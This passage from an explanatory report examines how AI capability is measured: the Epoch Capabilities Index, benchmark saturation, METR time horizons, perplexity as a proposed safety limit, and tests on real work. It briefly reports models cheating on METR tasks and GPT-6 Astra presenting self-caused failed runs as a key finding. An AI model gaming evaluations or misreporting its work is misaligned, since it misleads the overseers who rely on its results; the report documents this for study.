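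Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations and so don't meet Borsboom's causal standard for validity. Researchers could train a model intensively in mathematics and see whether it also improves in law, or they could alter the parts of a model that seem to produce an ability and see which scores change. Kearns recommends the second kind of experiment and accepts that leaderboard data alone can't establish causes.

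A combined score can be useful even if it has no single cause. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Desai and colleagues point out that the parts of such a score need not correlate with one another. A baby with a good heartbeat but poor breathing still needs help, and the total is useful because each part matters to the baby's health.

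The parts of a composite score like the Apgar define what it measures. Dropping breathing from the Apgar would change what it measures, and the score can't be used to judge conditions it leaves out. By contrast, if a single ability caused all the results on a set of benchmarks, one good benchmark could replace another without changing what the index measures.

AI benchmarks seem to lie between these cases. Their correlations are strong enough for results on some tests to predict results on others, which isn't true of a mere list. Thomson's theory would also justify predicting performance on a new task, as long as the task uses many of the same small skills as the existing tests. Such predictions become risky when the task needs skills that those tests hardly use.

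Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because the models' scores on it are all the same and can't correlate with anything. Models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't store long-term memories, but a table of their scores could still have a very strong general factor without showing that memory was missing.

### The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one number, which makes sense only if scores on them tend to rise and fall together. The evidence supports this for most text-based capability tests. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2's score measures a single thing inside the model, but the claim requires only that Fable 5.2 lead GPT-6 Astra on most kinds of intellectual work.

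A higher index supports such a claim more strongly when the lead is larger. In the example where specific parts have a variance of 1, a model whose general level is 3 units higher than a rival's will beat it on about 98% of new benchmarks. With a lead of half a unit, it will win on about 64%. These units are not points on Epoch's index, so the percentages don't apply directly to Fable 5.2. But they show why a small lead, such as the one over Astra, is much weaker evidence of an advantage across most fields than a large one.

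Fable 5.2 and Astra also came out within months of each other, so the relevant correlations are those among models of about the same age. These are probably lower than the headline figures, and nobody has measured them well for the newest models.

The evidence is most limited for work with images. Ilić and Gignac used only text, and Zhu left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had results on it. People do a lot of visual work on computers, from design to reading medical scans, and a lead on mostly text-based benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better than Astra at it.

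## Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Even if many benchmarks draw on a shared ability, no single benchmark can track it for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, could not be used to compare OpenAI's first GPT model with GPT-2, because both would score zero. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in language, has the opposite problem, since strong models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires linking several benchmarks.

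### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. For each benchmark, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above.

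The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on one choice in this calculation. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and others a few dozen, so the researchers used the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest from dominating. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best scores 92%, treating the 400 questions as 20 gives an index of 0.86, which is high. The ordinary formula, which uses all 400, gives 0.05, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the ordinary formula to their data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same category. The study is therefore a good guide to the relative saturation of benchmarks, but a poor basis for estimating how many are saturated.

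Models have not mastered all 29 benchmarks either. The index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it would also count a benchmark as saturated if five models were stuck at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can end it.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. A difference that small could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The researchers found no sign that keeping test questions private helps prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter.

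### A curve for each benchmark

Epoch AI built its index to get around saturation. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function of a(C − D), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The curve is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

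The table uses made-up values, with a slope of 0.1 for both benchmarks.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (D = 120) | Hard benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
| 174 | 99.5% | 80% |

The two stronger models differ by 53 percentage points on the hard benchmark but by less than five on the easy one. A tester who used only the easy benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

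Real scores follow a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K's school problems but 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on FrontierMath.

Item response theory uses the same curve, usually for the chance that a student answers a single question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many developers and leaderboards don't publish results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the models' answers wouldn't change.

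### Linking models that never took the same test

The formula can be turned around to show how far a model stands above or below a benchmark. If p is the score, then

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose an old model has taken only the easy benchmark in the table and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 80%, which puts it 14 points above that one. We can't compare the two models yet because we don't know the distance between the benchmarks.

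A third model tested on both benchmarks makes the comparison possible. It scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts it about 30 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it about 10 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore about 40 points more difficult, and the new model is 40 + 14 − 10 = 44 points ahead of the old one.

An estimate that relies on a single link like this is sensitive to small changes in score. If the third model had scored 97% on the easy benchmark rather than 95%, the same calculation would put the new model about five points further ahead, which is as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Near the top of the curve, two or three lucky answers can shift a capability estimate by several points. The treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H criticised, matters for the same reason. A score of exactly 100% would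 imply infinite capability, so whoever runs the calculation has to replace it with something slightly lower, and the result depends on how much lower.

Using many links at once makes the estimates steadier. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

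The estimated capability of the best models rises fairly steadily over time. The method doesn't assume this trend, because the calculation doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model.

The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most of the scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve, where it is difficult to tell a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method somewhat overestimates their difficulty. The estimates will change as better models achieve higher scores.

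Any faults in the scores also affect the index. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from leaderboards and company reports, which often don't. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only their better results, and that some train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective reporting because they include unfavorable results, but they do less about training for benchmarks. If every developer's new models gained equally from practice on public benchmarks, the index would rise just as it would if the models had become more capable.

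### What a point means

Capability (C) and difficulty (D) affect the predicted scores only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Neither would multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a point should be.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI wanted more convenient numbers and assigned the two models 130 and 150, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's index.

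The ratio of two models' scores depends on the numbers chosen for the anchors. Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-5 scores 150, but this doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable, because different anchors could have made the scores 74 and 50, or 1,074 and 1,050. Comparing differences between scores is safer. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whatever numbers are chosen for the anchors.

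It is harder to establish whether equal differences represent equal gains. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But this depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Someone could replace every capability value with a number that doubles for each five points on the index, then adjust the curve to predict the same scores. Both versions would fit the data equally well, but a straight-line trend on the original index would be exponential on the new scale.

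The choice matters because people care about different things. On the hard benchmark in the table, a model's score rises 23 percentage points as its index value goes from 150 to 160, but only three points from 190 to 200. By contrast, when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. If that relation still held, a steady 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

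The index rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the older kind, a ratio of about 2.3. Changing the anchors would not affect this ratio, but using a different curve could, so anyone claiming that progress is speeding up needs to specify the scale.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the histories that contained none. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, someone who initially thought a speed-up was as likely as not should be only about 72% confident after such a report. When the researchers applied the method to real models, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

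Epoch AI's later analysis is stronger because it includes many more recent models. The faster rate is based on 13 record-setting reasoning models released between September 2024 and June 2026. The analysis compares two kinds of model whose release periods overlap, since the older series continues until February 2025. It is good evidence that the best models have improved faster since reasoning models arrived, but no evidence that the rate has kept increasing since then. A straight line fits the reasoning models fairly well for most of that time.

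### Differences that one number hides

A model's index is a good but imperfect guide to its score on any one benchmark. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an index of 146 scored 10% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, with an index of 142, scored 19%. On average, the predictions of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

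Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills.

They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the main dimensions in nearly the same data. The first corresponded roughly to the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because models that scored high on it were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a combination common among Claude models.

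Because of Claudiness, the choice of benchmarks can affect which company is ahead, just as changing the weights of different domains can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 is a Claude model, so its exact lead over an OpenAI model may depend partly on how many coding benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

To show some of these differences, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. A model whose software index is lower than its mathematics index is not necessarily worse at software than at mathematics in any absolute sense.

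Read this way, Lee's software engineering figures put Fable 5.1, at 167, three points above its general index of 164, and GPT-6 Astra, at 164, two points below its general index of 166. Astra had the advantage in mathematics.

The domain indices aren't evidence independent of the general index. The general index includes all the mathematics and software benchmarks, so doing well on them also raises a model's general score. Only the cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks from outside the general index. Domain scores also rest on less data. Epoch AI gives a model a domain score if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

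### The record of 174

Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is five points above Astra's 169, but Astra's score was previously 166. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so a model's score can change when new models or benchmarks are added, even if nobody has retested it. A recently released model's score is especially likely to change because it starts with few results. On a benchmark like the hard one in the table, raising a score from 60% to 70% increases the implied capability by more than four points. Epoch AI also changed its method, which shifted scores by about one point on average, but this would explain Astra's whole three-point rise only if it affected Astra unusually strongly. The exact cause is unclear, but the two models' scores should come from the same calculation. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's old 166 would make the lead look like eight points instead of five.

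The margin of error is also large compared with the lead. Claude Fable 5, the last record-holder in Epoch AI's September data, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If Fable 5.2 and Astra each had a margin of about three points and their errors were independent, Astra would have roughly a 3% chance of actually being the more capable model. With margins of four points, the chance would be about 7%.

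Margins of four points are plausible, because uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. GPT-5 has no interval, since its score is 150 by definition. GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. However, some of this extra uncertainty is about the size of a point, and changing that size would stretch or shrink the scores of Fable 5.2 and Astra together without changing their order. The intervals also don't show how the scores would change with a different selection of benchmarks, because Epoch AI calculates them by repeatedly resampling the scores it already has.

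Using data up to the start of September, Epoch AI projected that a new record-holder in the second week of November would score about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. If the trend had continued unchanged, only about one such model in twenty would have scored this high. A one-point revision could move the score well inside the range or clearly outside it, so the record alone is only weak evidence that progress has sped up further.

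The longer comparison, with GPT-5, is much more secure. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line when it came out in August 2025. At the trend's rate of 14 points a year, scores would have risen about 18 points over the following 15 months, and Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. That 24-point lead is several times any plausible margin of error, and no reasonable change in the benchmarks is likely to reverse it. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to only about four months of progress at the usual rate.

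According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from both public and internal benchmarks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on this version. Different benchmarks produce different scales, so the gap between this score and Epoch AI's 174 doesn't mean that Epoch AI has underrated the model. But scores within Anthropic's version can be compared, and Lifland notes that the company has an unreleased model at 186.3. The best model on the public index was therefore probably not the most capable one that existed by early December.

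## Measuring progress by task length and by text prediction

Epoch AI chose the size of a point on its index by convention, so a point means little outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a task takes a human expert, which is a unit people already understand. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text. Neither measure depends on estimates of how hard different benchmarks are, so both can be used to check trends in the index.

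### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people take one hour and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

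chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. The chance falls to 23% for a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon. It is 80% for a 48-minute task, about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon.

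The gap between the two horizons can be even wider for real models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would be little more than a minute in the example. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it well.

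A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

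### What METR has found

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On the new set, the horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the choice of tasks affects this measure too.

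The estimates are weakest for the best models, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advises against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that prediction much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above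 16 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, since 12 hours in February would grow at that rate to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that any result from 20 to 250 hours would also have fitted.

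The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that varied with task length would change the doubling time too. If METR gave harder tasks to faster people, it would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the growth of the horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

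A steady doubling time doesn't show that capability is growing exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was about an hour. The small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes may explain part of the rapid growth between these models, but it cannot explain the growth since then.

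In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can establish whether AI is "improving exponentially". Fithian's result shows that hours, though equal units of human time, are not equal units of difficulty for a model.

### What the hours leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon can automate all jobs, partly because nearly all its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in one field were a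 hundred times shorter than in software, and both doubled every four months, that field would be a little over two years behind.

The trends in other fields matter more to a claim about general progress than the headline figure for software, because they are evidence that the improvement extends beyond programming. However, METR still has to choose and time the tasks in each field.

Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has a clear goal and a program that can check the result, whereas a programmer's colleagues may also care whether the code is easy to maintain. METR accepts this objection too, and found that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

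The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on long programming tasks therefore doesn't carry over to everything an AI researcher does.

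Critics also ask whose time METR measures. The professionals it times have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project before, and someone who knew the code well would often be faster. METR therefore compares an eight-hour task with a day's work for a new employee or a freelancer. This matters a great deal to an employer who wants to know what work a model can replace, but less for the rate of progress. If people who knew the code were always three times faster, every horizon would be a third as long and the doubling time would not change.

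### Loss and perplexity

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score these predictions, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity.

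If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers perplexity from 2.72 to 2.46.

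In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that text prediction is the best place to look for the source of progress in AI. A good predictor can also compress text, because it can give likely tokens short codes. Pachocki thinks that most other methods in AI only use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. The idea is somewhat intuitive, since following a proof makes it easier to predict the last line.

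OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models (models as they stand after pretraining) on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but it has not yet tested that prediction.

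In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

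Part of this change may be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. On this account, loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. This fits the view that some of the acceleration was common to both companies and some was OpenAI's recovery.

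Comparing developers is harder than comparing one developer's models, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, the same total error over a passage gives twice the loss per token. OpenAI has also changed how its models divide text since GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. The post also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

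### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity in shared safety standards. Developers would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this measure.

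To game this limit, a developer would have to make a model look worse at prediction than it needs to be. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

Ivanov also used 19 downloadable reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue despite a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress happened without better text prediction. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models.

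These figures give some support to both sides. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' index scores, and the results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, so loss is informative about capability. But Ivanov's data come from a period without a cap. If a cap led companies to put more money into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, progress at a fixed perplexity could speed up and the cap would achieve less than Ivanov estimates.

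### When different measures agree

If the time horizon doubles with every five points on the index, the index's trend implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figure of 3.6. Ivanov cites a steeper trend of 16.6 points a year, which would imply 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure.

This agreement makes it less likely that the trend is an artefact of either scale, because a mistake in METR's human times or a poor choice of curve for the index would affect only one of the measures. But they share other weaknesses. They cover many of the same models, give programming a large role, and reward skill at problems with checkable answers. If companies trained heavily for such problems, both measures would rise quickly even if models made little progress on other work.

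Almost all measures of AI have improved since 2023, so it means little when two of them agree on the direction. Agreement on changes of pace is a harder test, and loss has disagreed with the other scales twice. Loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5, which came out between them, was far better than GPT-4 at competition mathematics. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in its trend at that time.

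The first disagreement has a fairly clear explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, though this helps a great deal with mathematics. Techkoll also cites Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning raised index scores substantially with almost no change in loss. METR's researchers offer a possible explanation for the second disagreement. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and OpenAI's models may have relied on this skill and on text prediction to different degrees over time. The researchers suggested this in a research note that had less review than METR's reports.

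A trend can combine separate events even when it appears in several capability measures. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI tools that help its researchers, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have reached the same advance in reinforcement learning a year later. Agreement between the index and METR's time horizon can't show which explanation is right, because both measures would rise faster in either case.

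## Comparing test scores with performance on real work

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon have risen together, but both reward skill at problems with checkable answers. To find out whether models with higher scores also do better work, researchers have to give the models real work and assess the results.

### Designing a fair check

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. A university can check an entrance exam, for example, by comparing students' exam marks with the grades they earn a year later. Zhu predicted scores on a hidden benchmark from scores on eleven others, which is an easier test because it predicts performance on another benchmark rather than on real work.

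Anyone who checks an AI benchmark against real work should choose the real-world outcome before seeing how the models do on it. Models are so uneven that a person who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a job that a favoured model does well. The standard should be the one people have to meet, such as whether a client would pay for the design. The prediction should also be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "Fable 5.2 will meet more of the client's requirements than GPT-6 Astra" rather than "Fable 5.2 will be useful".

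Many published impressions of new models don't meet these conditions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In one trial, Mollick asked the model to create the most impressive thing it could for readers, and judged the resulting video about as good as an expert's. Because the model chose its own task, the video is better evidence of its best work than of how it handles work that other people need. Mollick also notes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

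Comparing test scores with performance on real work also requires models with a wide range of scores. If a university admitted only applicants with exam marks between 95 and 97, the marks would be almost useless for predicting which of them would get better grades, even if the exam was excellent.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on 11 tasks based on the work of Epoch AI's staff. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task, and no human help. Epoch marked the results against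 the requirements it sets for its employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted any of the tasks, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on those that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but its chart was too crowded to communicate much, while the one Epoch's designer made was clean and simple.

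Some requirements are much easier to meet than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the jobs. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates charting in its daily work. Dropping the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but it hides progress. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and scores 100% on a twelfth, including the twelfth raises its average to 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

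The October results are also a small test of Epoch's index. At the time, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and Epoch later considered Astra's lead 99% likely to be real. The two models did about equally well on the work tasks, but this is only weak evidence against the index, because 11 tasks are too few to detect a small lead. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points. Larger differences were easier to see. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and they struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

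In November, Hong found that all six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the employee standard. Like a saturated benchmark, a test that every model fails can't rank them, so this result doesn't help compare Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rubric scores are more useful for the comparison. If Fable 5.2 is more generally capable than GPT-6 Astra, it should do better on the same tasks. With the variation assumed above, it would have to lead by about 12 points, or two standard errors, to safely rule out luck. General capability also covers most kinds of work, so a single average isn't enough. On GDPx, for example, Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

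### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, or an average of $600 each.

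In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good. This is close to a fair check because a paying client would recognise the standard.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 (approximate) |
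|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

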